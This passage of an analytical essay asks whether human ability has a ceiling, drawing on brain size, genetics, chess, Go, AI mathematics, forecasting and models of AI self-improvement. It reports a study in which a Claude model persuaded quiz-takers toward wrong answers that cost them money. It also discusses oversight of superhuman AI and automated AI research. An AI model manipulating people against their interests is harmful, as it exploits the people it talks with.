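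If slow signals had stopped the brain from growing, they would still stop it today, however plentiful food is. But Hofman's own figures suggest that slow signals were not what stopped it. If processing capacity peaks at two to three times the brain's present size, brains stopped growing well short of the peak, probably because the gains were getting smaller while the difficulties of feeding a large brain and giving birth to a large-headed baby were not.

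### Do people with larger brains score higher?

People with larger brains tend to have slightly higher IQs. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined brain scans and test results from 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in IQ. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points higher on average. In about 58 percent of randomly chosen pairs, the person with the larger brain has the higher IQ.

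The first such study to use MRI, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51, but later and larger studies found weaker ones. Pietschnig and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which studies they included and how they analysed them, with most in the mid-0.20s. Tests that measure *g* especially well gave a correlation of 0.31. Researchers were more likely to publish strong correlations than weak ones, so the true figure is probably somewhat below 0.24.

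We can infer little from this about what a much larger brain could do. One standard deviation of brain volume is about 125 cubic centimetres, so Hofman's optimal brain of 3,500 cubic centimetres would be about 17 standard deviations above the average. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation, that is roughly 60 extra points. The lowest estimated correlation gives 25 points and the highest gives 93. All three figures assume that the relation between volume and IQ among ordinary brains continues far beyond the largest human brains.

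They also assume that the extra volume causes the higher scores. Good nutrition before birth could increase both, in which case enlarging the brain by some other means might not raise scores. Larger brains also have different proportions. A study of more than 3,000 people, described in Neuroscience News' *Bigger Human Brain Prioritizes Thinking Hub, But at a Cost*, found that the networks linking the frontal and parietal lobes take up a greater share of the cortex in larger brains. These networks also showed signs of using more energy. If they matter most for reasoning, total volume is an imprecise measure of the brain tissue that reasoning depends on.

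Brain size could matter more than its weak correlation with intelligence suggests, because the correlation comes from people whose brains differ in size by perhaps 10 or 20 percent and also differ in many details of wiring and chemistry. Similarly, engine size might predict lap times poorly among racing cars with similar engines, even though a car with an engine three times as large could be much faster.

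### How much room the genes leave

Genetic evidence suggests far more room for improvement. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) estimates that most of the inherited differences in intelligence come from about 10,000 genetic variants, which are places in the DNA where people differ. Each variant has a tiny effect, and the rarer version usually lowers ability.

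In a simple version of Hsu's model, everyone has a 10 percent chance of carrying the unfavourable version at each of the 10,000 places, so the average person carries 1,000 unfavourable variants. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30. Hsu suggests that John von Neumann, whom Nobel laureates in physics considered much quicker than themselves, may have been six standard deviations above the average in intelligence. In this model, such a person would still carry about 820 unfavourable variants.

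Someone with no unfavourable variants would be 1,000/30, or about 33, standard deviations above the average. Hsu's figure is about 100, because he simplifies the calculation by ignoring how rare the unfavourable variants are. No one is anywhere near such a combination, because inheriting it by chance is extremely unlikely.

Breeders have achieved changes of this size in other species. In one maize experiment, after more than 100 generations of selection for oil content, the high-oil and low-oil strains differed by 32 times the original standard deviation, and the high-oil strain's oil content was still rising. Farm hens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild hens.

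Hsu's estimate of the number of variants is very uncertain. He compared the DNA of several thousand people and looked for about 40 extra genetic differences per standard deviation of ability, but random variation in the data was at least as large as that signal. A different number would change the result, but only a drastically lower one would rule out ability above that of the most able people alive.

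A more serious problem is that effects may not add up so far outside the normal range. Suppose the benefit of favourable variants shrinks as they accumulate, so that someone *z* standard deviations above the average on a simple count gains only 10 × (1 − e^(−z/10)). At *z* = 1 the gain is 0.95 instead of 1, a difference that the uneven size of IQ points could easily hide. At *z* = 33 it is 9.6 instead of 33. Studies of existing people estimate a variant's average effect in people who also carry about a thousand unfavourable ones, and that effect may be quite different in someone who carries almost none.

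Genetic variants can also have several effects. Bostrom and colleagues note that one version of the APOE gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but protects children against diarrhoea. If many of the variants that lower ability protect people in some other way, replacing all of them could be disastrous. Hsu's finding that the unfavourable versions are mostly rare is somewhat reassuring, because selection tends to make a variant rare when it does more harm than good. But selection acted in past environments, and a variant's effects may be different today.

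The examples from farming also show that the gains from adding favourable variants must eventually stop. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, so breeders can't get her to lay much more than one a day, however many favourable variants she has. Maize can't be more than 100 percent oil. A brain with every favourable variant would still be made of neurons with slow fibres and subject to the limits on wiring.

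To find out which genetic variants affect ability, researchers have to separate the effects of genes from those of family environment. Parents who pass on favourable variants may also provide more books and better schools, so a variant can predict a child's success without causing it. Researchers can separate the two by comparing siblings or adjusting for the parents' DNA, because children inherit a random selection of their parents' variants. In 2022, Aysu Okbay and colleagues used data from about three million people to build a genetic score that explained 12 to 16 percent of the differences in length of education. About half of the association remained after they adjusted for the parents' scores. An effect half as strong explains a quarter as much variation, or about 3 to 4 percent.

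Part of the genetic effect is therefore real, and the loss may be smaller for intelligence than for education, which depends more directly on parents' money and expectations. But the score captures too little of the causal effect to justify designing a person 33 standard deviations above the average. The case that people could be more intelligent than the most intelligent people today is much stronger, because it requires only that the genetic effects keep adding up slightly beyond the range in which they already do.

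### Which limits would bind any mind

Food supply, the width of the pelvis and the length of childhood limit brains that a mother has to carry, deliver and feed. They would not limit an artificial mind, which could draw on a power station, whereas the brain runs on about 15 watts. Engineers designing such a mind also would not be bound by the slowness of natural selection or its inability to plan several steps ahead.

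Slow nerve fibres limit any brain made of neurons, including one with perfect genes and unlimited food. According to Hofman, even the fastest fibres need 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the cortex. Light covers 15 centimetres in about half a nanosecond, which is millions of times faster. A mind with faster connections could be much larger than a brain before delays became a problem.

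Other constraints apply to minds of every kind. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of parts, whatever the parts are made of. Time spent on one problem is not available for another, so a machine, like the forager, has an optimal level of persistence. No signal travels faster than light. In a mind spread around the Earth, a signal could take 67 milliseconds to reach the far side even at light speed, more than ten times as long as a signal takes to cross the human cortex.

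## Have machines passed the levels where people stopped improving?

Machines aren't limited by skull size or slow nerve fibres, so comparing them with people provides a test that human data alone can't. In several demanding activities, the best people stopped improving long before machines could compete with them. If people stopped because little more was possible, machines should stop at about the same level.

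### Plateaus and asymptotes

Gray (2017), in *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, distinguishes plateaus from asymptotes, which look alike on a graph of someone's performance. On a plateau, people have stopped improving because of their method, and a better one would let them improve again. At an asymptote, they have reached the best that any method allows. In noughts and crosses, for example, careful play always secures at least a draw, so no machine can beat the many children who learn to play perfectly.

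People often get worse at first when they look for a better method. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (Gray and Lindstedt, 2017) describes dips in performance while someone tries out new methods, followed by a leap once one works.

A score can also stop rising while people still improve. Rahman and Gray, in *Towards Precise Measures of Individual Performance in Complex Tasks* (2021), studied nine people who each played the video game Space Fortress for 31 hours. Players steer a ship around a fortress, ideally in small, slow circles. One part of the score gives six points a second inside a large hexagon and three outside it, so it reaches its maximum once a player stays inside. Nearly all the players kept learning to fly closer to the fortress after that, but this part of the score no longer changed. Anyone who saw only that score would have mistaken the test's ceiling for an asymptote in the players'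 skill.

### Chess and Go

The best human chess players have improved little in a generation. Garry Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851 in 1999, and the highest rating since is Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. In late 2023, Carlsen was at 2839 and the leading chess program, Stockfish, was at 3545, as the journalist Timothy Lee reported in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. On the Elo scale, a lead of 706 points means odds of about 58 to 1. Carlsen has a similar lead over a strong club player. People and programs earn their ratings mostly in separate competitions, so the gap is approximate, but it is certainly large.

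People's own games showed signs of this room for improvement. For endgames with few pieces, computers have worked out the best move in every position. Rahman and Gray describe a study that compared players' moves with these best moves. Players at every level, including those rated above 2300, made more mistakes in positions where few of the possible moves were good.

Go is a better example of a plateau, because people themselves later rose above it. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning. The quality of play hardly changed for decades, then improved soon after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Professionals also began to play more previously unrecorded moves,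 and these became more likely to be good.

A player who copies a program will score well when another program rates the moves, so some of the measured improvement may be imitation. But these programs beat every human player, so copying them is also a way to play better. The players had seen better moves, while their brains had not changed in those few years. The earlier decades of flat results were therefore a plateau rather than a limit on human ability.

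### Mathematics in 2026

Machines may surpass people only in games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner. Mathematics is a harder test because progress often depends on finding an idea that nobody has had.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that the number of pairs can never grow much faster than *n*. Nobody found a substantially better arrangement for almost 80 years. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as *n* raised to a fixed power greater than 1. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the power can be 1.014.

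Erdős's grid is based on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* in which *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and therefore produce more unit distances. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew the theory this required.

Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), thinks people missed the disproof because finding it required an unlikely combination of conditions. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough class field theory, an advanced part of number theory, to complete the proof. If one in ten of the relevant mathematicians met each condition, and the conditions were independent,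 one in 10,000 would meet all four.

The result shows that the best human work could be improved on, but perhaps not that doing so took a deeper kind of thinking. Timothy Gowers, another contributor, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, also says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model didn't invent anything fundamentally new. People could also improve on the model's work. Sawin found a simpler version of its argument, as well as the explicit power.

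A proof of a much more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, followed six months later. The hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight bound on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution, although Anthropic's model Claude had made progress on a related problem. By October, AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself that he had developed with Claude.

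The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independently written programs had checked it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Written versions came to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Reading that many pages at ten minutes each, eight hours a day, would take over 14 years.

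This was joint work, so it doesn't measure what a machine can do alone. Alpöge spent months guiding the search, and MoveTheNeedle.news (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Still, mathematicians without such help, including some of the best, had failed for 167 years. The proof also shows that the ability to keep an enormous argument consistent is an advantage that a clever person with pencil and paper can't easily match. But a much shorter proof may exist, in which case people may have lacked an idea more than the capacity for a long argument.

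Mathematics also has proven limits. In 1984 three mathematicians proved that the number of unit distances among *n* points in the plane can't grow faster than *n* to the power 4/3, so no mind can find arrangements that beat this rate. The best possible exponent is between 1.014 and 4/3, but nobody knows where in that range it lies.

### Where chance sets the limit

Chess and mathematical proofs involve no luck, but many important outcomes depend on it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks leave AI as much room to outperform people as chess does. They expect many other tasks to have a high "irreducible error", the error that remains because outcomes are partly random, and they think people are already close to that minimum. They predict that AI will not meaningfully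 outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

Forecasters' usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, shows how such a limit works. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability *p* and someone forecasts *f*, then

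expected score = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose that, on all the available evidence, a government has a 70 percent chance of lasting the year. Someone who forecasts 60 percent can expect a score of 0.22, and someone who forecasts 70 percent can expect 0.21. No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect a score below 0.21, so one who is ten percentage points off can expect to improve by only 0.01.

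But this limit depends on what forecasters know. Suppose there are 100 such governments, and someone who follows the local news in every country can tell that 75 of them have a 90 percent chance of lasting and 25 have a 10 percent chance. The average chance is still 70 percent, but the best expected score falls to 0.09. A machine that reads far more than any person could therefore pass a limit that seemed to be set by chance.

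In chaotic systems, extra information brings diminishing returns. The economist Noah Smith explains in a 2026 essay, republished by Asia Times, that a tiny error in measuring the present state of such a system grows into a huge error in predicting its future. If errors double every three days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only about 30 days.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) found leading models more accurate than the crowd on 464 questions, but well behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Later that year, *AIA Forecaster* reported results as good as experts' on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, still found a gap of 0.017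 Brier points between models and superforecasters, roughly as much as models had improved in the preceding year (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*). By mid-2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best systems about level with superforecasters.

That comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The newest models answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the result. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI on questions taken from prediction markets. On the forecasting site Metaculus, AI was close to the crowd in May 2026 but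 still far behind professional forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

Prediction markets provide some evidence of a limit. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had been shown. Most of them (442) would have done better by copying the price, and none demonstrably beat it. The price may already reflect nearly everything anyone can learn about the event, or there may have been too few questions to detect a small advantage.

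Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will level off near the superforecasters at forecasting. This has held so far, since nobody has shown that AI clearly beats the best human forecasters, but it has barely been tested because models have only just come close to that level. Another year of gains as large as the last one would put AI clearly ahead.

They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and here the evidence points the other way. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz for money while either another person or a Claude model tried to talk them into particular answers. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. The model was more persuasive, whether it argued for right answers or for wrong ones, which cost the quiz-takers money. But the human persuaders were untrained, so an experienced salesman or fraudster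 might have done better, and the quiz-takers didn't know they were acting against their interests.

Another experiment did find diminishing returns in persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger language models wrote only slightly more persuasive political messages than models a tenth of their size or smaller. They measured how far a single message changed readers' opinions. Most people probably won't change a political opinion much after one message, however well it is written, but a long conversation may leave more room for persuasion.

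### Is the world like a chess game?

Lee generalized from such cases and expected AI to level off near human performance on many tasks, because it would run out of human knowledge to learn. He thinks knowledge limits most important work. A physics student who reaches the frontier of her field after 20 textbooks won't gain a superhuman understanding by reading 180 more. Chess is different because both players see the whole board and the rules determine exactly what each move does, so more computing power always helps a program look further ahead.

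The unit distance result is a good reply to the textbook example. The tools it used were already in the literature, but few people working on Erdős's problem knew them, and the people who knew the tools had little reason to think about points in a plane. Although extra textbooks add little if they repeat what a reader already knows, they add a great deal if they come from a field her colleagues have never studied.

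Lee's other example is harder to answer. Thomas Edison tried some 1,600 materials in his search for a good light-bulb filament, and Lee doubts that thinking could have replaced those trials. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told him that a more intelligent designer might need fewer trials, by choosing a design that works even if some of the measurements are off. The remaining trials would still take time, however. If a project takes 100 days of thinking and 900 days of experiments, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster finishes it in just over 900 days, only about a tenth less time. If better ideas also cut the experiments by two thirds, the project takes just over 300 days.

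A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and a computer can check the proofs an AI model writes. In both cases failures do little harm and are detected quickly. Someone who develops a drug or a new form of government has to wait to see how well it works. That slows progress, but it doesn't put a ceiling on what someone can eventually learn.

### The "no human ceiling" assumption

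Google DeepMind plans its safety research on the assumption that AI won't stop at the human level. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this "no human ceiling" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They see no fundamental obstacle in current methods that would limit AI to human abilities, so they treat greater abilities as a serious possibility. Because people may be unable to supervise such systems unaided, the plan relies partly on AI to help supervise them.

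Not seeing an obstacle is fairly weak evidence that there isn't one, but Shah and colleagues add two arguments. The first is that machines that only matched people could still achieve far more by working in greater numbers and at higher speeds. For example, 1,000 copies of a system that does a researcher's work at ten times the usual speed would do 10,000 years of research in a year. The second is that machines can work directly with kinds of data that people don't naturally understand. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can by intuition.

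These arguments support the assumption as a claim about AI's overall abilities, not about every task. For example, a thousand copies of a forecaster who already gives the true probability will each have the same expected score as the original. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Smith quotes, accepts that machines will have greater speed and memory, but thinks intelligence itself has an optimum. He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder", where improvements eventually become too small to matter. He also points out that people can make up for some of their limits with notes, computers and colleagues. Smith replies that colleagues have to compress their ideas into words to share them, while a machine can use a pattern that is too complicated to explain.

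It can be hard to tell from a benchmark whether a machine has reached such an optimum. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark is saturated, which is equivalent to a test ceiling for people. Mistakes in the answer key can also make scores level off below 100 percent. If 3 percent of the listed answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97 percent. Models can match people without saturating a benchmark, though. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that AI could still exceed superforecasters on ForecastBench.

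### How to recognise a limit beforehand

A task probably has a limit near human level if people can already find the best answer, as in noughts and crosses, or if the remaining errors come from chance or from facts that nobody can obtain. Forecasting elections a year ahead may be one example. Smith suggests that choosing where to have lunch is another, since a brilliant mathematician is no better at it than other sensible people. When answers exist but are hard to find, as in chess and mathematics, a long halt in human progress is poor evidence of a limit.

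The clearest way to tell them apart is to compare the best human performance with a proven optimum. Before 2026, mathematicians knew of no arrangement in which the number of unit distances grew like *n* raised to a fixed power greater than 1, and had proved only that the power couldn't exceed 4/3. Nobody had therefore shown that Erdős's grid was the best arrangement, though the gap didn't guarantee that a better one existed.

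When no optimum has been proven, one way to look for a limit is to check whether people who use different methods stop at the same level. Agreement among mathematicians about the unit distance problem was weak evidence of a limit, because most of them had started from Erdős's grid and his belief that it couldn't be beaten by much. It would be much stronger evidence if superforecasters, markets and AI systems all levelled off at the same accuracy while working from separate information. At present they are far from independent, because AI systems often have the market price before they answer.

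In forecasting, researchers could also check directly for a ceiling. They could collect all the events to which the best forecasters gave a 70 percent chance, and ask other people and machines to pick out the ones that would happen. If nobody could do this better than chance, those forecasters would be at the limit of what anyone could then know, but if a machine could, they would only have been on a plateau. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and researchers could start with questions that both the superforecasters and the machines answer.

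## How do forecasts of machine intelligence use human data?

AI already does part of the work of building better AI. Many forecasts of machine intelligence depend on whether this feedback will accelerate progress or gradually weaken. Nobody has yet observed research by machines far more capable than the best researchers, so forecasters rely partly on data about how much people differ.

### The growth equation

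In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Forecasters often describe the feedback with one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

*A* is the ability of the best AI on some scale, dA/dt is how fast *A* is rising, and *k* is a constant that scales that speed. The exponent *r* measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. When *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of progress, and *A* grows exponentially. When *r* is between 0 and 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the table, *A* starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year.

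| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

With *r* at 1.5, *A* would become infinite in year 20, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Some factor the equation leaves out would become dominant before then, though the equation could still describe growth well over a large range.

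When *r* is 0.5, each equal increase in ability adds less to the speed of progress than the one before. But *A* still eventually passes any given level, so diminishing returns of this kind don't imply a ceiling.

In the economic models that Ord reviews, *A* stands for efficiency. An AI that needs half as much computing power can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and the copies act as extra researchers. In these models

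r = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and growth accelerates toward a singularity. If β is 0.8, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Ord calls this a labour explosion, because the number of researchers grows while their intelligence stays the same.

Test scores couldn't be used to estimate *r* for intelligence itself, because *r* depends on the scale of measurement. If *A* grows exponentially, *r* is 1. The logarithm of *A* then rises in a straight line, so *r* is 0 on the logarithmic scale.

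### The sceptics and the replies

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. One of his reasons is that AI methods often improve quickly at first and then stall. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, a system can improve forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence.

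Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... He is right, but the sum grows slowly. A system that starts at 1 and improves by these amounts would need more than 12,000 improvements to reach 10, which would take about a thousand years at one improvement a month.

The philosopher David Chalmers had made a more optimistic assumption in 2010. His proportionality thesis, which Yampolskiy describes, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next AI. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, the 25th is nearly 11 times as capable as the original. But if the improvement shrinks by a tenth each time, from 10 percent to 9 and then 8.1, no generation exceeds about 2.65 times the original's capability.

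Chalmers supported the thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they could design. This is weak evidence about typical returns, because we know about Turing only because his ideas succeeded.

François Chollet drew the opposite lesson from human data in a 2017 essay. He argued that most people with exceptionally high IQs accomplish little, so intelligence can't be the main limit on achievement. But ability could have large returns even if most very able people accomplish little. At the patent rates found for the general public and for one group in the top 1 in 10,000 of ability, a country of a million people would have 15 patent holders among its 100 ablest people and about 10,000 among everyone else. Most of the ablest 100 would have no patent, and almost all patent holders would come from outside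 that group, even though its members were 15 times as likely to hold one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2013 that our ancestors' brains improved under fairly steady selection, with no sign that the cognitive returns to those improvements were shrinking steeply. That is a reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but language and accumulated knowledge account for part of what people can do, and the evolutionary record ends with the human brain.

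The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the singularity hypothesis on more economic grounds. He argues that good ideas get harder to find and that a few slow steps can hold up a whole process. The growth equation already accounts for the first problem through β, which rules out a singularity only if it is at least as large as λ. The second problem is more serious because the equation has no term for steps that extra researchers can't shorten.

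### How Walsh uses the Flynn effect

Walsh uses the Flynn effect to support an argument separate from the one about diminishing returns. He distinguishes being good at a task from being able to improve one's own ability, and says that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. As an example, he notes that IQ, without the usual renorming, "has increased over the last century but only slowly". He suggests that electronic brains might struggle in the same way. Yampolskiy's reply doesn't mention the Flynn effect.

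Walsh's argument depends on how slow the rise was, not on the recent plateaus and falls. The rise is also a poor model of AI self-improvement. Twentieth-century societies built schools and iodised their salt, but few of the people responsible were trying to raise test scores, and nobody redesigned the brain, whereas engineers can change an AI's learning algorithm directly.

Walsh wrote in 2016 that deep learning had not improved itself. Ord lists several contributions AI has since made to its own development, including a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, code for new AI systems and experiments to improve them. These examples show that AI progress can feed back into itself, but not that this will lead to runaway improvement.

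### A scale for research taste

The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released in December 2025, explicitly uses differences between people. It forecasts when AI will take over AI research and how fast progress will be after that. Its main measure of capability is effective compute, the amount of training computation that today's methods would need to produce an equally capable system. Better algorithms therefore raise effective compute even without more chips.

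In the model, how fast algorithms improve depends on the number of experiments researchers run multiplied by their research taste, which is their skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. A team with twice the taste makes twice the progress from the same number of experiments.

The scale for taste is based on human researchers. The median researcher at a leading AI company has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations (SD) above the median, has a taste of 3.7. The SD refers to skill among researchers, so +3.1 SD doesn't mean an IQ of 146.

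The model then assumes that each additional SD multiplies taste by the same factor, both among people and for some way beyond them. The modelers cite a survey of 12 people in support. They calculated from the answers that an SD between the 90th percentile and the top is worth about as much as an average SD between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 or 0.95, depending on the assumed number of researchers. They warn readers not to put much weight on this. The model also includes an upper limit on taste, which makes growth slower than the constant factor implies but matters little near the human range.

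The AI Futures Project, which developed the model, reported in a 2026 update that Lifland had raised his estimate for the best researchers from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo also uses 4, and their colleague Brendan Halstead uses 4.35.

Differences of this size can change the forecast. Whether better taste alone can keep speeding up research depends on two rates. The first is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, which was 0.248 at the original median settings. The second, 0.315, reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Because the first rate is smaller, each doubling of research speed takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. If the best researchers had 5.3 times the median researcher's taste instead of 3.7, and everything else stayed the same, the two rates would be equal. Above 5.3, each doubling would be faster than the last. A survey of 12 people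 can't reliably distinguish 3.7 from 5.3.

### Beyond the best researcher

Even a perfect measurement of human researchers would leave a larger uncertainty about returns beyond the human range. A taste of 3.7 at +3.1 SD implies that taste is multiplied by about 1.53 for each SD. The table extends this rate beyond the human range and compares it with a version in which returns stop at +4 SD.

| Skill | Taste if every SD brings the same factor | Taste if returns stop at +4 SD |
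|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| +3.1 SD | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| +4 SD | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| +6 SD | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| +9 SD | 45 | 5.4 |

In a normal distribution, only about one researcher in 32,000 is more than 4 SD above the mean, so a company with a thousand researchers probably has none. Both versions fit every human observation behind the model, and surveying 12,000 people instead of 12 wouldn't help choose between them.

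For an AI at +6 SD, work that takes a year in the first version takes about 2.3 years in the second. In the second version, the feedback from taste also ends at +4 SD, because making AI more capable beyond that point no longer speeds up research. Progress could then continue only through more computing power, more copies or greater speed.

A forecast also needs an estimate of how far extra computation moves AI along this scale. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses, with very large uncertainty, that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's skill by about 1.2 SD of the human range in a given profession. He bases this partly on five exams, on which GPT-4 scored between 0.5 and 1.9 human SD higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute.

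Greenblatt got a much higher figure from human brains. He estimates that people whose brains are 12 percent larger, a difference of about one SD, score about 0.3 SD higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 steps of 12 percent, which would add 6 SD of IQ. The largest review of brain scans found a correlation of 0.24, which would make the gain just under 5 SD. Greenblatt reduces his figure further, partly because ten times the training computation allows a model only about three times as large. He also gives the brain comparison less weight than the record of AI systems. That seems wise, because the comparison extends a relation found among ordinary brains far beyond their range of sizes.

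Forecasts also depend on whether they measure human ability by rank or by standard deviations (SD). Greenblatt considers another rule, in which ten times the effective compute improves an AI's rank among professionals twentyfold, for example from 1,000th best to 50th. At 1.5 SD above the average, this rule agrees with the SD rule, because a rank 20 times better is about 1.2 SD higher. But if an AI already matches the best person in 3.5 million, at +5 SD, the rank rule makes it equal to the best in 70 million, while the SD rule makes it equal to the best in 3.5 billion.

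Greenblatt prefers the SD rule overall because Go programs have surpassed people by more than the rank rule would predict. He suspects that ranks work better near the level of the best people. He also warns that returns could fall steeply just past the human range even though nothing within that range suggests it, much as in the second version in the table.

### Measuring taste in machines

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives forecasters some direct evidence of how AI models compare with human experts at directing research. Models directed experiments on eight AI research tasks while a separate AI wrote the code, so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the results. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks in the same way, with the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics chip. A model that matched the best expert's score in half the computing time received a multiplier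 of 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, achieved 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Opus 5.5 may not yet have reached the range where the two versions differ. There were about three experts per task, and the best of three randomly chosen researchers is typically 0.85 SD above the median. On the AI Futures Model's scale, that researcher has about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste. This would put Opus 5.5 at about 3.3 times the median, slightly below the best human researchers. The comparison is rough, because the experts may have been better or worse than typical researchers at a leading company.

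But the multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would pass 5.4 times the median about two months after Opus 5.5, and 12.6 times the median about six months after it. If returns stop near +4 SD, tests of this kind could soon show it.

The apparent speed depends on what is measured. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores, ignoring computing time, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no significant acceleration. When they put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, the model's probability that better taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as on their small tasks.

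Most real research lacks the clear scores that guided the models on these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks, the models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also found no idea with a new component in the 540 final submissions they examined from the models, or in the experts' submissions.

AI is worse at judging research ideas before anyone has tried them. Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of several AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for experienced researchers. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose and rank 415 experiments, then ran as many as possible, including those the agents ranked last. The agents' top choices were better than random picks, but not measurably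 better than the first experiment they had written down. AI may therefore be better than experts at choosing experiments when a score guides it, but still worse at deciding which problems deserve attention.

### Why measured returns can't settle the matter

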